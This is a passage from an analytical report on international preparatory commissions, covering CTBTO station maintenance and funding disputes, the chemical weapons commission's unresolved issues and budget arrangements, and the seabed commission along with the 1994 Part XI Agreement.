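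Preparations for inspections have also continued, but slowly. The commission scheduled its third large field exercise for October and November 2026 in Namibia, twelve years after the second, in Jordan. The first was in Kazakhstan in 2008, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* (2025). An exercise lets inspectors test methods and equipment on real terrain even if some legal questions about real inspections remain unsettled. The EU strongly supported the exercise but said that later inspection work would have to take possible savings into account.

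### Who pays for ageing stations

At the end of 2025 the commission had certified 293 of its planned 321 stations, meaning that it had checked them against its technical standards. Another eight were finished but uncertified, two were under construction, and work had not started on thirteen. Six months later the number of certified stations had not changed. The network is nearly complete, and keeping it running is now the more expensive problem.

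Some of the equipment has reached the end of its planned life. The secretariat has postponed replacing machines that have proved reliable, but warned that it could not do so indefinitely. In 2023 it proposed a two-stage response, with the first stage covering urgent needs in 2024 and 2025. In 2025 it gave members detailed options and costs for the second stage. Australia then said it regretted that cuts to the proposed budget would postpone any decision on long-term funding, which members were still discussing in August 2026.

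The auxiliary seismic stations are a particular difficulty. The network is to have 120 of them to supplement its 50 primary stations. The treaty requires each host country to pay the ordinary running costs of its auxiliary stations, including security. This works well enough where a station belongs to a national network with its own maintenance programme, but some developing countries have no such network and have struggled to pay.

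The commission cannot amend the treaty, so any lasting solution would need members to subsidise stations that the treaty expects hosts to fund. Hosts that already fund their own stations might reasonably object. For now, the EU, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan help with voluntary contributions. Two stations in Indonesia and one in Kazakhstan resumed operation in 2025, and the secretariat bought new equipment for stations in Bangladesh, Djibouti, Morocco, Peru and the Philippines. This support has kept instruments working, but donors can end it at any time.

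Members have also attached political conditions to routine maintenance. The G-77 said repeatedly in 2025 and 2026 that building, maintaining or moving a station must respect the territorial integrity of states. It did not name a station, but under such a principle, repairing an instrument on disputed land could lead to an argument about sovereignty.

The secretariat has nevertheless continued much of its work under its existing authority. In 2025 it maintained or gave technical support to more than 130 stations, worked on 62 projects to replace or renovate equipment, and made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had failed or were about to. It spent $158 million, well above the year's budget, by drawing $23.5 million from a capital investment fund and $11.9 million from other multi-year funds. Such reserves protect a programme from a year or two of deadlock, but they also hide the harm deadlock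 does.

In the first half of 2026, the share of data arriving from certified stations remained high, though it fell somewhat for stations that detect low-frequency sound in the atmosphere and those that collect radioactive particles. The freeze had barely begun by then, so the figures cannot show whether the network will keep performing well during it.

### China's stations and data

The commission certified only one station in 2025, an infrasound station in China. Infrasound stations detect sound too low for people to hear. Floyd visited China from 20 to 25 October at the government's invitation. He afterwards praised China for starting the certification of two auxiliary seismic stations, according to the Global Times (2025), a Chinese state newspaper. That year the commission was also renovating primary seismic stations at Hailar and Lanzhou, and it made maintenance visits to two Chinese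 radionuclide stations.

The U.S. State Department reported in 2020 that China frequently blocked the flow of data from its stations to Vienna, as DiNanno recounts. China had clearly become more cooperative about equipment by 2025, but the newer evidence does not directly show whether it sends data without interruption. Certification shows only that a station meets the commission's standards. A government can let technicians build and certify a station and still interrupt its data later.

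The G-77 and China regularly describe the monitoring system as "provisional and testing in nature". The description is accurate, but it also helps any host that wants to limit what it provides, because it is harder to insist on uninterrupted data for a system still being tested than for one already verifying a ban. Many other developing countries use the same wording, so it would be unfair to treat it only as a Chinese excuse.

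### The American case for paying less

DiNanno made the critics' case in a report for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, during Joe Biden's presidency. He argued that a supposedly interim body had lasted nearly three decades at great expense to the United States, which had not ratified the treaty. He also argued that fewer nuclear tests had not meant fewer nuclear weapons, and that Russia, China and North Korea had all improved their arsenals while the commission operated.

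DiNanno's most specific complaint was about what he called "double billing". The United States pays dues to the commission in Vienna, and its Defense Department spends millions more each year running American monitoring stations. He proposed that the United States pay about 22 per cent of the upkeep of its own stations, roughly its share of the UN budget, and that the commission pay the rest. He also wanted future American funding to depend on clear goals, and other governments to answer for stations that stopped sending data. He wrote that a Russian station shut down in 2019 after a failed missile test, possibly to hide information about the fallout.

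The billing argument is weaker than it looks. Under the treaty, each host country is supposed to pay for its own auxiliary seismic stations, so American spending on them would not duplicate any other payment. Nine of the commission's 62 renovation projects in 2025 were at American facilities, including some in Alaska, Hawaii and Guam. If the commission paid for part of that work, the United States gets more back than DiNanno acknowledges.

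Supporters of the commission cite its monitoring network's record. Australia told the plenary that the network had detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and the EU says it provides independent and reliable data. This does not refute DiNanno's point about arsenals, but the treaty bans explosions, which mainly makes it harder to develop new designs and does not stop a country from building more of a weapon that already works.

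DiNanno's complaint about stations that send no data is stronger, because a commission without a treaty in force has little power over a host that withholds data. Cutting its funds would not give the commission more power and could delay work such as its 2025 renovation of three stations in Russia and two in China. A targeted condition, such as tying some voluntary funding to reliable data, would address his complaint better than a general cut, which would also reduce support for countries that send everything they collect.

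DiNanno also faulted Floyd for not challenging Russia and China in public. When asked about American claims that Russia had carried out very small nuclear tests, Floyd said he was not aware that the United States had shared detailed evidence. DiNanno saw this as a broken promise, because Floyd had assured American officials before his appointment that he would confront both governments. But an executive secretary who accused a member without seeing the evidence would damage the secretariat's claim to be impartial. The accused government would still host monitoring stations and could object to the next budget.

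## The chemical weapons commission, 1993-1997: technical questions left open by consensus

The commission that prepared for the Chemical Weapons Convention also gave every signatory a seat, but it lasted only a little over four years and took every decision by consensus. The convention bans chemical weapons, requires states that have them to destroy them, and opens parts of the chemical industry to inspection. Its signatories created the commission on 13 January 1993 through the Paris Resolution. The United States, Russia and China were all members. The commission built an organisation that could start inspecting soon after the convention took effect, but left it 63 unresolved issues, many about how inspections should work.

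### A voting rule that nobody used

The Paris Resolution very probably allowed a vote. In *Draft Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission*, Kenyon and Sims (2000) compared it with the 1996 test-ban resolution to draft a similar text for biological weapons. They listed the main points on which they had to choose between the two resolutions or write something new, and the decision rule is not among them. Their draft repeats the test-ban formula for voting when consensus fails. Kenyon had reason to know the rule because he had run the chemical weapons commission's secretariat. Yet members took all their decisions by consensus, according to the OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Final Report* (1997).

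Most of the negotiating took place below the plenary, in two working groups that divided the work as the test-ban commission's groups later did. Working Group B, which handled verification, set up about twenty expert groups over the four years, on subjects such as analytical chemistry, weapons storage and challenge inspections (which one party can demand on another's territory at short notice). Any member could attend any group, and recommendations normally had to circulate three weeks before a decision. Only about 90 of the 160 members came to each plenary session in 1996, which left many governments with no delegation in the room to object.

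In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, Stock reviewed the commission's first year and saw its size as the greatest challenge. A fairly small group of countries had negotiated the convention in Geneva, but all the signatories were now negotiating the details. He also warned that "unnecessarily detailed discussion of procedures" could slow the work.

Members did settle some contentious matters early by trading. At the first session, in February 1993, the chairman announced an understanding that if the executive secretary came from a developed country, the first head of the permanent organisation should come from a developing one (OPCW Preparatory Commission, *Report of the Preparatory Commission*, 1993). Members then appointed Kenyon, who was British, as executive secretary, and four years later José Bustani of Brazil became director-general. The test-ban commission has no similar understanding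 that would prevent a contest for its top job.

### Low concentrations and the meaning of "production"

The convention sorts the chemicals it controls into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers substances with few peaceful uses, while industry uses many of those in Schedules 2 and 3. A factory that handles more than a set amount of a listed chemical must normally declare it and may then receive inspectors. But many commercial mixtures contain only a little of a listed chemical, and the convention left the parties to adopt guidelines on when the concentration is too low to matter. The Paris Resolution gave the commission the task of drafting them.

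Governments disagreed because the limit decides how many factories have to file declarations. A low limit imposes paperwork and possible inspections on companies that pose little risk, while a high one could let a company avoid declaring a large quantity of a dangerous chemical by diluting it. The experts never agreed on a figure, and the commission listed the question as unresolved in April 1997.

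Each party then applied its own rule. According to a leaked American cable from March 2004 (WikiLeaks, 2004), Italy reported a threshold of 0.5 per cent and Switzerland 1 per cent, and no other delegation reported one below 30 per cent. A plant working with a 10 per cent mixture would therefore have had to declare it in Italy but not in many other countries. British delegates were surprised that some governments thought the evidence too weak to justify moving from 30 per cent to much lower limits. These governments may have divided differently a decade earlier, but the trade-off between cost and coverage was the same.

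In the OPCW's *Guidelines for Provisions Regarding Scheduled Chemicals in Low Concentrations* (1999), the parties acknowledged that differing national rules might lead to uneven inspections. They confirmed that a declaration should depend on both the amount of the chemical and its concentration, but described the concentration limit as "yet to be determined". According to Chemistry International, the limit was one of three topics that dominated a meeting of officials and companies held just before the 1999 decision. On 19 May 2000, according to a later OPCW decision, the parties adopted limits for Schedule 3 and for the precursors in part B of Schedule 2. By then, more than seven years had passed since the commission received the task, and the toxic chemicals in part A of Schedule 2 still had no agreed limit.

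The meaning of "production" proved much easier to settle once the convention was in force. Some manufacturers use enzymes or living cells to make chemicals, and members could not agree whether this counted as production. If it did, biotechnology plants might have to file declarations. The commission had defined the word for facilities that make Schedule 1 chemicals, and the parties adopted that definition in May 1997 in OPCW's *The Meaning of "Production" in the Context of Schedule 1 Production Facilities* (1997). The commission had reached only "tentative understandings" on the general definition.

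On 5 December 1997, about seven months after the convention took effect, the parties settled the general question. OPCW's *Meaning of “Production” as Defined in Article II, Subparagraph 12(a)* (1997) counts making a listed chemical by a "biochemical or biologically mediated reaction" as production. On the same day, the parties decided how governments should add up and report their national totals for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, another question left over from the commission. They did not settle the meaning of a related phrase, "production by synthesis", which OPCW's *Meaning of “Production by Synthesis” in Part IX of the Verification Annex* (1998) referred to a scientific advisory board.

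### The equipment list and the bill for inspections

Two other disputes show more clearly what individual governments wanted. The Paris Resolution called for a list of approved inspection equipment. The commission wrote specifications, bought about 15,000 items and used most of them to train inspectors, but it could not agree on the list. Kelle (1997) pointed out in *Setting Up the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* that without one, a country could refuse any equipment it disliked.

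China and India had wanted separate equipment lists for different types of inspection, which would have limited what inspectors could bring to each. They dropped this demand at the first conference of the parties, in May 1997, but India still held up a single list by insisting that all the equipment be commercially available. On the last day of the conference, India accepted a compromise that lets a country examine the equipment before inspectors bring it in and refuse any item it has had no chance to examine. The commission had failed to resolve the dispute, but the conference did so in less than three weeks, partly because inspections were due to begin the following month.

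The second dispute was about verification costs. The convention makes states with chemical weapons pay for verifying the weapons' destruction, but the commission could not agree on which costs this covered. The United States, which had a large stockpile to destroy, proposed that the organisation pay most of the costs first and recover them after each inspection. Most other members objected because this would have raised the organisation's budget and their own contributions. The United States agreed in May to pay from the start for everything "directly and unquestionably related" to verifying the destruction of its weapons, in Kelle's words. The parties did not adopt a full formula until November 1998, according to *The Future BTWC Organisation* by Feakes (1999), who worked at the chemical weapons organisation.

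A vote in the commission would have achieved little on such questions, because members could only recommend texts to the future conference of the parties, where the losing side could reopen the argument. A vote might also have slowed ratification by the United States and Russia, the two states with the largest declared stockpiles, since a defeat over inspections of their own weapons would have given opponents at home another reason to delay. It was also easier for members to put the questions on a list and leave them for later.

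### What the commission passed on

The Paris Resolution gave the commission 23 specific agreements, provisions and guidelines to draft. The commission completed ten of them, according to *The CWC Paris Resolution* (Feakes and Kenyon, 2000). While working on the list, its experts found another 46 issues that they thought needed an answer. The final report sets out everything still open in April 1997, and the breakdown below counts its numbered paragraphs.

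| Subject | Unresolved issues |
|---|---|
| Rules, council seats and budget for the first conference | 3 |
| Staff rules | 1 |
| Drafting tasks set by the Paris Resolution | 13 |
| Chemical weapons and the sites that make, store or destroy them | 16 |
| Chemical industry | 8 |
| Old and abandoned weapons | 6 |
| Other administrative matters | 5 |
| Challenge inspections | 4 |
| Confidentiality | 3 |
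| Other inspection procedures | 3 |
| Technical cooperation and assistance | 1 |
| **Total** | **63** |

The issues varied greatly in importance. One concerned castor bean processing plants, and another concerned how to report weapons that one country keeps on another's territory. The thirteen unfinished drafting tasks included procedures for challenge inspections and for investigating the alleged use of chemical weapons. These procedures would matter most in a crisis, when governments would find it hardest to agree on them.

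The organisation received its first declarations in May 1997 and began inspecting in June, improvising where it had no agreed rule. By their fifth annual session, in May 2000, the parties had formally decided only 12 of the 46 additional issues. The staff or the executive council had settled another ten in practice, and 24 still had no formal decision. Feakes and Kenyon, who compiled these figures, warned against reading too much precision into them. They also found that experience had made some questions easy to answer after years of fruitless discussion and made others irrelevant.

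Kenyon had led the commission's staff, so he had an interest in judging it favourably. But the early start to inspections supports his view that most of the gaps were tolerable. Staff had frequent chances to work out a sensible practice during routine inspections. The same approach works less well for challenge inspections, because staff cannot develop a practice without carrying them out.

### Budgets in two parts

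Members reached consensus on money more easily than on verification, though with some difficulty. The 1993 budget was $8.84 million, of which the United States paid about 25 per cent, Japan 12.5 per cent, Russia 6.7 per cent and China less than 1 per cent. According to the OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Report of the Preparatory Commission* (1993) on its April session, the main argument was over interpreters.

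Latin American countries and France wanted interpreters at every level, including meetings of experts. Asian countries insisted that any new service fit within the existing budget. Russia thought the expert groups should do without interpreters, and Japan feared that members would abuse the service. The chairman proposed interpreters for the plenary and working groups, with requests from the expert groups decided case by case. Every group accepted this, but several read reservations into the record, and the Latin American coordinator called it a "delicate consensus".

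Members later made consensus easier to reach by treating silence as consent. The secretariat circulated the draft budget for early 1997, no member objected by 15 November 1996, and the plenary approved it the following month. Members used the same method for the agreement with the Netherlands on the organisation's headquarters. An objector had to write to the secretariat by a deadline, which takes more effort than staying silent but is still easy for a determined government.

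The budget's most useful feature was its division into two parts. Part I paid for the commission's ordinary work and came to 115.5 million Dutch guilders over the commission's lifetime, roughly $65 million at the exchange rate it used in 1993. Part II paid for the last six months of preparation, including hiring and training inspectors. Members approved Part II in advance and reviewed it every year, but the money became due only when the 65th state ratified, because the convention would take effect 180 days later. Members had at first allowed for the 65th ratification to come as early as July 1994. It came in October 1996, and the arrangement spared them from paying idle inspectors in the meantime.

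The Paris Resolution set no penalty for members that did not pay. Kenyon and Sims thought this had not been a serious problem in such a short-lived body, but recommended that any successor adopt the test-ban rule on suspending votes. The final accounts seem to support that recommendation. In mid-April 1997, two weeks before the convention took effect, 97 members still owed 11.25 million guilders for Part II, about 37 per cent of its budget. By 5 May the sum had barely changed, according to the OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Final Report Addendum* (1997).

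### A budget for an unknown membership

The commission also had to draft the permanent organisation's first budget, which was much harder because nobody knew which states would be members. In December 1995 the commission sent the method and assumptions back to its experts. A year later, several delegations warned that the draft's assumptions might "prove to be invalid", according to the OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Report of the Commission* (1996) on its December session.

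The main doubt was almost certainly whether the United States and Russia would ratify in time. Much of the planned inspection work was at weapons destruction sites, and Feakes later found that the salaries of inspectors stationed permanently there made up most of the costs that possessor states had to repay. Without the two countries, the organisation would have needed far fewer inspectors and would have lost the American contribution, about a quarter of the commission's own budget.

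Kenyon proposed a draft with several options, so that members could choose one when they knew more. The members accepted this approach, asked him for a report on possible scenarios, and decided to review the two countries' progress at their next session. At that session, their last, in April 1997, they discussed the question again and passed it to the conference of the parties, according to the OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Report of the Commission* (1997). The 1997 budget was among the 63 unresolved issues.

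A budget with options was probably the best the members could produce, even if it looks indecisive, because they could not have learned by voting what the US Senate or the Russian parliament would do. They might have prepared the options sooner, since the risk was already plain in July 1996. In the OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Report of the Commission* (1996) from that month, members stressed the importance of both countries being among the original parties.

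### How a fixed date changed behaviour

Hungary became the 65th state to ratify on 31 October 1996, which fixed the convention's entry into force for 29 April 1997. Members had prepared in July by authorising the secretariat to arrange training and temporary offices, and by inviting governments to pay their Part II contributions early into a blocked account. In January, 148 trainee inspectors began their courses. The secretariat's authorised staff rose from 123 to 229, but it had filled only 175 posts by mid-April.

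The expert groups' aim also changed in December 1996, when the commission told them either to solve each outstanding problem or to agree on wording that described the disagreement. This helped them finish on time, but it also made it acceptable to stop negotiating without a solution. At the last session, members did agree on what it meant for a country to have "buried" chemical weapons on its territory or "dumped" them at sea, and on which of these it had to declare. They left other questions open, including whether such weapons could be subject to a challenge inspection.

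The date also put pressure on governments that had not ratified. Only parties could vote at the first conference, which would open on 6 May, choose the executive council and set the first budget. The convention also restricts trade in listed chemicals with non-parties, and bans trade with them in Schedule 2 chemicals from three years after entry into force. By 15 April, 74 states had ratified, and at least six more, including the United States, did so in the following two weeks. China also took part in the conference as a party, according to OPCW's *Report of the First Session of the Conference* (1997).

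Russia ratified only after the conference, so it attended in May as a signatory without a vote, alongside Pakistan and Iran. The three asked for the right to speak in all meetings, apparently with China's support, but the United States and others wanted a visible difference between members and non-members. The parties refused, though they repeatedly switched from committee to plenary sessions so that signatories could give their views. Russia, which had one of the two largest declared stockpiles, therefore had no vote in the final decisions on the first budget or the equipment list.

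Signatories of the test-ban treaty have never faced such a penalty for delay, because that treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed states ratify it, and some have not. The chemical weapons rule was riskier because any 65 states could bring the convention into force, so it might have begun without either large possessor, the United States or Russia. The deadline seems to have helped secure American ratification, since the Senate had to choose between joining on time and letting other states set the rules, but Russia still did not ratify in time.

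### Whether consensus wasted the four years

Critics can fault the commission's record on its central task. Its experts left more than half of the drafts assigned to them unfinished, and some disputes they had argued over for years ended within months of the convention's entry into force. Kelle wrote that "dearly held and mutually exclusive positions" had prevented agreement on the most serious issues, and he doubted that further consultations would do better.

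But consensus did not determine how long the commission lasted. Only four states had ratified by the end of 1993 and 60 by July 1996, so even a commission that voted on everything would have had to wait for the 65th ratification, which the treaty needed to enter into force. Clearer inspection rules might have persuaded some governments to ratify sooner, though crowded parliamentary calendars probably delayed many small states more than disputes over the rules did. The main harm from leaving technical questions open came later, when countries applied different rules to the same chemicals and the permanent organisation spent years working through the backlog.

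Consensus plausibly kept the possessor states in the commission, but this is hard to prove. The United States, Russia and China remained members throughout, and all three eventually ratified. None of them ever lost a vote in the commission, so nobody knows how they would have reacted to losing one. Joining did not guarantee full cooperation. Feakes and Kenyon report that the United States submitted no declaration of its chemical industry in the first three years, and that this caused several new disputes over which countries' factories inspectors should visit.

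The first conference offers some further evidence that governments accommodated states whose cooperation they needed, whether or not they could outvote them. *CWC Treaty Article 08* allows the conference the same two-thirds vote when consensus fails. Most members opposed the American proposal on inspection costs and might well have had the votes to defeat it, but they negotiated a compromise, as they did with India over equipment.

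## The seabed commission, 1983-1994: what happened when the United States stayed away

The United States was a member of both the test-ban and the chemical weapons commissions, but it boycotted the one that prepared for the International Seabed Authority, which licenses mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Governments created the Authority in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. They expected companies to start collecting polymetallic nodules, lumps on the deep seabed that contain manganese, nickel, cobalt and copper.

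The commission could not change the mining rules that kept the United States away. Other governments eventually rewrote them in separate talks that the United States attended. Germany, Britain and others that had held back then joined the Convention, but the United States never did.

### Members and observers under Resolution I

For eight years the law of the sea conference took its substantive decisions by consensus. On 30 April 1982 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the finished Convention and lost by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The package that passed included Resolution I, which created the commission. The resolution is annexed to the conference's Final Act (United Nations, 1982), a formal record of the talks that a government could sign without accepting the Convention.

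Any state that signed or joined the Convention became a member. A state that signed only the Final Act could "participate fully in the deliberations" as an observer but could not take part in decisions. Rule 3 of the commission's own rules, quoted in the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *Preparatory Commission for the Sea-Bed Authority and Tribunal* (1983), also admitted states that had signed neither document, though they could speak only at a chairman's invitation. These terms were more generous than the test-ban commission's rule for host states.

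Resolution I left the commission to set its own voting rules but required members to follow the conference's procedure when adopting them. Members had to make every effort to reach consensus and could vote on substance only when those efforts were exhausted. The first session opened in Kingston, Jamaica, on 15 March 1983, with 99 of the 125 members and 17 observers present. Delegations spent most of its four weeks in closed meetings of regional and other groups. They agreed on the commission's structure by consensus, but did not adopt its rules of procedure until a second meeting in August and September.

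The commission mostly wrote recommendations and drafts for the future Authority. But it could also register companies and governments that had already invested in seabed mining, and the Authority would have to honour those decisions. The UN's regular budget funded the commission, so governments that had rejected the Convention were also asked to pay.

### Why the United States refused even to observe

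The United States objected to Part XI of the Convention, which covers mining. A background paper from 1991, reprinted in the International Seabed Authority's *Secretary-General's Informal Consultations on Outstanding Issues* (2002), sets out the rules that troubled industrialised countries. The Authority would license others to mine and also have its own mining business, the Enterprise. Parties to the Convention would fund half of the Enterprise's first mine with interest-free loans and guarantee its debts for the rest. If the Enterprise could not buy the technology it needed on the open market, private mining companies would have to supply theirs at a fair price.

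Part XI also capped seabed production at 60 per cent of the growth in world nickel consumption, to protect countries that mined the same metals on land. Negotiators had expected the cap to allow eight to ten mining projects by 2000, but demand grew so slowly in the 1980s that the estimate fell to about two.

The rules on future amendments were probably the hardest for the United States to accept, because they could have bound it to obligations that its Senate had never approved. Fifteen years after commercial mining began, the parties would hold a conference to review the system. If they could not reach consensus within five years, three-quarters of them could adopt amendments, which would bind every party once three-quarters had ratified them.

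President Reagan had returned the United States to the negotiations in early 1982, saying that he would support ratification if the treaty met six objectives. That February and March, American negotiators took part in a meeting on three unfinished subjects, including the preparatory commission, according to a delegation report held by the Reagan Library. In July, Reagan announced that the United States would not sign the treaty.

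In a statement of 30 December (Reagan Library, 1982), President Reagan explained why the United States would also stay out of the commission. He said the commission would write rules for the mining system but had "no authority to change the damaging provisions". He also withheld the American share of its costs because the commission was, he argued, legally independent of the UN. The United States normally paid 25 per cent of the UN budget. A year later it deducted its share of the $6.3 million that the General Assembly had assigned to the UN's law of the sea office for 1984 and 1985, according to the Press' *U.S. refusal* (1983). At the usual rate, that share would have been about $1.6 million.

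Reagan was right that the commission could not amend the Convention, but that was a weaker reason for not sending an observer than for refusing to pay. The commission was about to draft detailed mining regulations, and an observer could have argued for better ones without being bound by them. Reagan's administration may have feared that attending would make the commission look legitimate and the refusal to pay look inconsistent.

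### Two systems for mining claims

The Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 already allowed the United States to license its own companies to explore and mine in international waters. The United States then made arrangements with other mining countries to keep their companies from claiming the same areas. In September 1982 it agreed with Britain, France and West Germany on a way to resolve overlapping claims. In August 1984 these four countries, along with Japan, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands, agreed not to license areas that another of them had already licensed. These agreements protected companies against rivals from the signatory countries, but they could not bind India or the Soviet Union.

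The commission offered a competing form of protection under Resolution II, which the conference had adopted with Resolution I. A "pioneer investor" that had spent at least $30 million on seabed mining by a set date could register a claim and gain the exclusive right to explore it. The applicant had to propose an area large enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The commission chose one part to reserve for the Authority and gave the applicant the other, of up to 150,000 square kilometres. The applicant did not know which part it would keep, so it had good reason to divide the area fairly.

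The American boycott also made this route unattractive to allied companies, many of which belonged to international consortia with American partners. A consortium could register if its sponsoring government had signed the Convention. But the Authority could not later approve its mining plan unless every country whose companies belonged to the consortium was a party to the Convention, so all the partners could lose their claim if one government stayed out.

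Resolution II required governments to settle overlapping claims before they applied, if necessary through arbitration ending by December 1984. They missed that date, and the commission registered its first investors, from India, France, Japan and the Soviet Union, only in 1987. Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, then UN Secretary-General, later said that the overlaps had at first seemed intractable and could have jeopardised the commission's work. He credited efforts inside and outside the commission, by "signatories and non-signatories alike", for the solution. Registration was the commission's clearest success, but it depended partly on cooperation from governments that had refused to join. France and Japan took part in both systems, so they had a direct interest in making the two compatible.

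By August 1993 there were six registered investors, including China and a joint organisation of mostly Eastern European states, and South Korea registered a year later. None of the Western consortia had registered. The commission temporarily waived the $1 million annual fee for registered investors, on condition that they explored some of the reserved areas without charge and trained staff for the Enterprise. A later report by the International Seabed Authority lists several matters the commission left for the Authority to finish, including how much investors had to spend and when they had to give up parts of their areas.

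The commission had much less success with Part XI itself. Members discussed the main American complaints for years, but they could recommend only what the Convention allowed. In spring 1993 they were still working on their final reports, according to the *Statement of the Chairman of the Preparatory Commission* (1993). Later in April, delegations in New York discussed what kind of legal instrument could replace the rules those reports were based on.

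### Talks outside the commission, 1990-94

Pérez de Cuéllar had begun the New York talks in July 1990. By then the Convention had almost all of the 60 ratifications it needed to enter into force, but few were from industrialised states. Developing countries had less reason to defend Part XI than in 1982, because private investment in seabed mining had virtually ceased and nobody expected commercial production before the next century. The United States was sceptical at first, but it joined the talks, in which roughly 30 governments took part.

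Participants first had to identify what would have to change. Britain named seven problems at the opening meeting, and by the second the list had grown to nine, including voting, the Enterprise and the cost of the new institutions. Participants kept no official records and made no commitments until they had discussed the whole list. This let governments explore concessions without defending them in public, but it also meant that most members of the commission had no direct part in the early bargaining. The commission's chairman attended the first meeting, and the Secretary-General's representative kept the members informed.

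In 1992 the new Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, opened the talks to every delegation, and between 75 and 90 attended. A smaller group still did much of the drafting. In August 1993 individuals from eleven countries, including the United States, Germany, Brazil, Nigeria and Indonesia, produced an anonymous draft called the "Boat Paper". It did not necessarily represent any government's position, but it quickly became the basis for negotiation.

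The Convention received its sixtieth ratification on 16 November 1993, which set its entry into force for a year later. The deadline hurried delegates, much as one would in the chemical weapons commission three years later. According to an overview in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI*, delegates revised the draft during the April 1994 meeting because of the urgency. They left voting and the Enterprise until late in the talks, when governments could see what they were getting in return. Russia reserved its position at the end because the draft omitted several of its proposals, but it could not stop the text from going to the General Assembly. The Assembly adopted it on 28 July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with 7 abstentions.

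Governments adopted a second treaty instead of formally amending the Convention. Under the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), the Agreement prevails wherever it conflicts with the Convention, and any state that later ratifies the Convention accepts both. States that had already ratified the Convention could sign the Agreement under a simplified procedure and become bound a year after its adoption unless they opted out. This allowed governments to change the rules before the Convention took effect without asking 60 parliaments to ratify again.

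The Agreement removed most of what the United States had opposed. Parties no longer had to finance the Enterprise, which would begin operating through joint ventures, and companies no longer had to hand over technology. The Agreement also dropped the production cap and the special procedure for imposing amendments. Investors would owe an annual fee only once commercial production began.

### Chambers that can block

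The Authority has an Assembly of all its members and a Council of 36, which makes most of the important decisions. The Council should decide by consensus. If it can't, a decision on a matter of substance needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and a majority in any one of four groups, called chambers, can block it. The table shows how many votes it takes to block a decision when every member votes.

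| Group | Seats | Votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| Large consumers or importers of the minerals | 4 | 3 |
| Large investors in seabed mining | 4 | 3 |
| Major exporters of the same minerals from land | 4 | 3 |
| Developing countries in the other 24 seats | Varies | More than half of the group |
| Whole Council | 36 | 13 |

The consumers' group reserves a seat for the country that had the largest economy on the day the Convention entered into force, which was the United States. Because the date is fixed, the United States would keep its claim to the seat even if another economy overtook it. It could not block a decision alone, because it would need two of the group's other three members to join it.

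The chamber system came from a note that the UN secretariat prepared for the October 1991 talks. Under the note's version, only consumers, investors and exporters could block decisions. Negotiators disagreed until the last months about whether developing countries should have a chamber too, and the final text gave them one. This made the system easier to defend as protection for several interests rather than a privilege for rich countries. It also made deadlock more likely, because any of four groups could now block a decision that most of the Council wanted.

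Mining applications have even stronger protection. If the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission recommends a plan, the Council must approve it unless two-thirds of those voting reject it, including a majority in every chamber. Two investors in a chamber of four could therefore save a plan that the rest of the Council opposed. If the Council makes no decision, the plan normally counts as approved after 60 days. Deadlock favours the applicant here, whereas in the test-ban commission's dispute over xenon measurements it favours the members who oppose action.

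### The finance committee and provisional members

The Agreement gave large contributors more individual power over money. It created a Finance Committee of 15 and guaranteed seats to the five largest contributors until the Authority could cover its administrative costs without members' dues. The committee decides substantive matters by consensus, and the Council and Assembly must base financial decisions on its recommendations, so any one of the five can hold up a budget recommendation. The preparatory commission deserves some credit for the committee, because its members were already working on one when the New York talks began.

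The Assembly also lost some of its freedom to overrule the Council. On budgets and any subject within the Council's powers, the Assembly can only accept the Council's recommendation or send it back. A majority of developing countries in the Assembly could therefore no longer impose a budget on the states that would pay most of it.

The third concession was provisional membership. A government that was applying the Agreement but had not yet ratified it could join the Authority with the same rights and duties as other members, including the duty to pay. After November 1996 it could stay only with the Council's permission, which depended on its making good-faith efforts to ratify. A provisional member that failed to pay its dues would lose its place. No provisional membership could last beyond 16 November 1998, whereas signatories of the test-ban treaty face no such time limit.

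Provisional members initially paid little for these rights because the UN budget covered the Authority's administrative costs through 1997, the year after the Agreement took effect. A government could therefore try out membership for three years before it had to contribute to those costs.

### Whether rewriting the rules worked

The United States signed the Agreement in 1994, after concessions that satisfied its negotiators, but has never ratified it or the Convention. The time limit on provisional membership gave the government a reason to hurry, but ratification depended on the Senate's consent, which the concessions had not won when the limit expired in 1998. In *Statement of John Norton Moore*, Moore urged the Senate to consent and complained that the United States was a "mere observer" at the annual meetings of the Convention's parties.

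The Agreement did much better at its wider purpose, however. It could enter into force only after 40 states had accepted it, including at least seven with early mining interests, five of them developed countries. It met this requirement in July 1996 without the United States. Germany had joined the Convention in 1994, and Britain followed in 1997. Without the Agreement, the Authority would probably have opened with few of the countries that had the money and technology to mine.

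The entry-into-force clause was important to this result. Negotiators designed the Agreement to attract the United States but did not make US ratification a condition, so the other governments could go ahead when the United States did not ratify. If the Agreement had required US ratification, as the test-ban treaty later did, the new rules might still not be in force.

The United States obtained most of the changes it wanted after refusing to take part for years, but other conditions also favoured those changes. Other industrialised countries objected to Part XI too, the collapse in demand for seabed minerals had made the old rules much less valuable to their defenders, and governments were turning towards market-based policies after the Cold War. A boycott by one country alone might have brought fewer concessions if others had urgently needed the system or expected to profit from it soon.

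In these concessions, developing countries gave up guaranteed funding for the Enterprise and access to technology, and they could not recover either when the United States failed to ratify. At the UN General Assembly's *101st meeting* (1994), one delegate said that the compromises had not eroded the principle that the deep seabed is the common heritage of mankind. The text does reaffirm this principle, but that matters less if the largest economy stays outside the system and licenses mining by itself.

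The United States is now moving in that direction. In 2026 its ocean agency certified an exploration application from The Metals Company under the 1980 law, which prompted a lawsuit (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The company expected a decision by mid-December on its licence and a permit to mine in international waters (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

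## Commissions open to states that had not signed: the Criminal Court and the high seas

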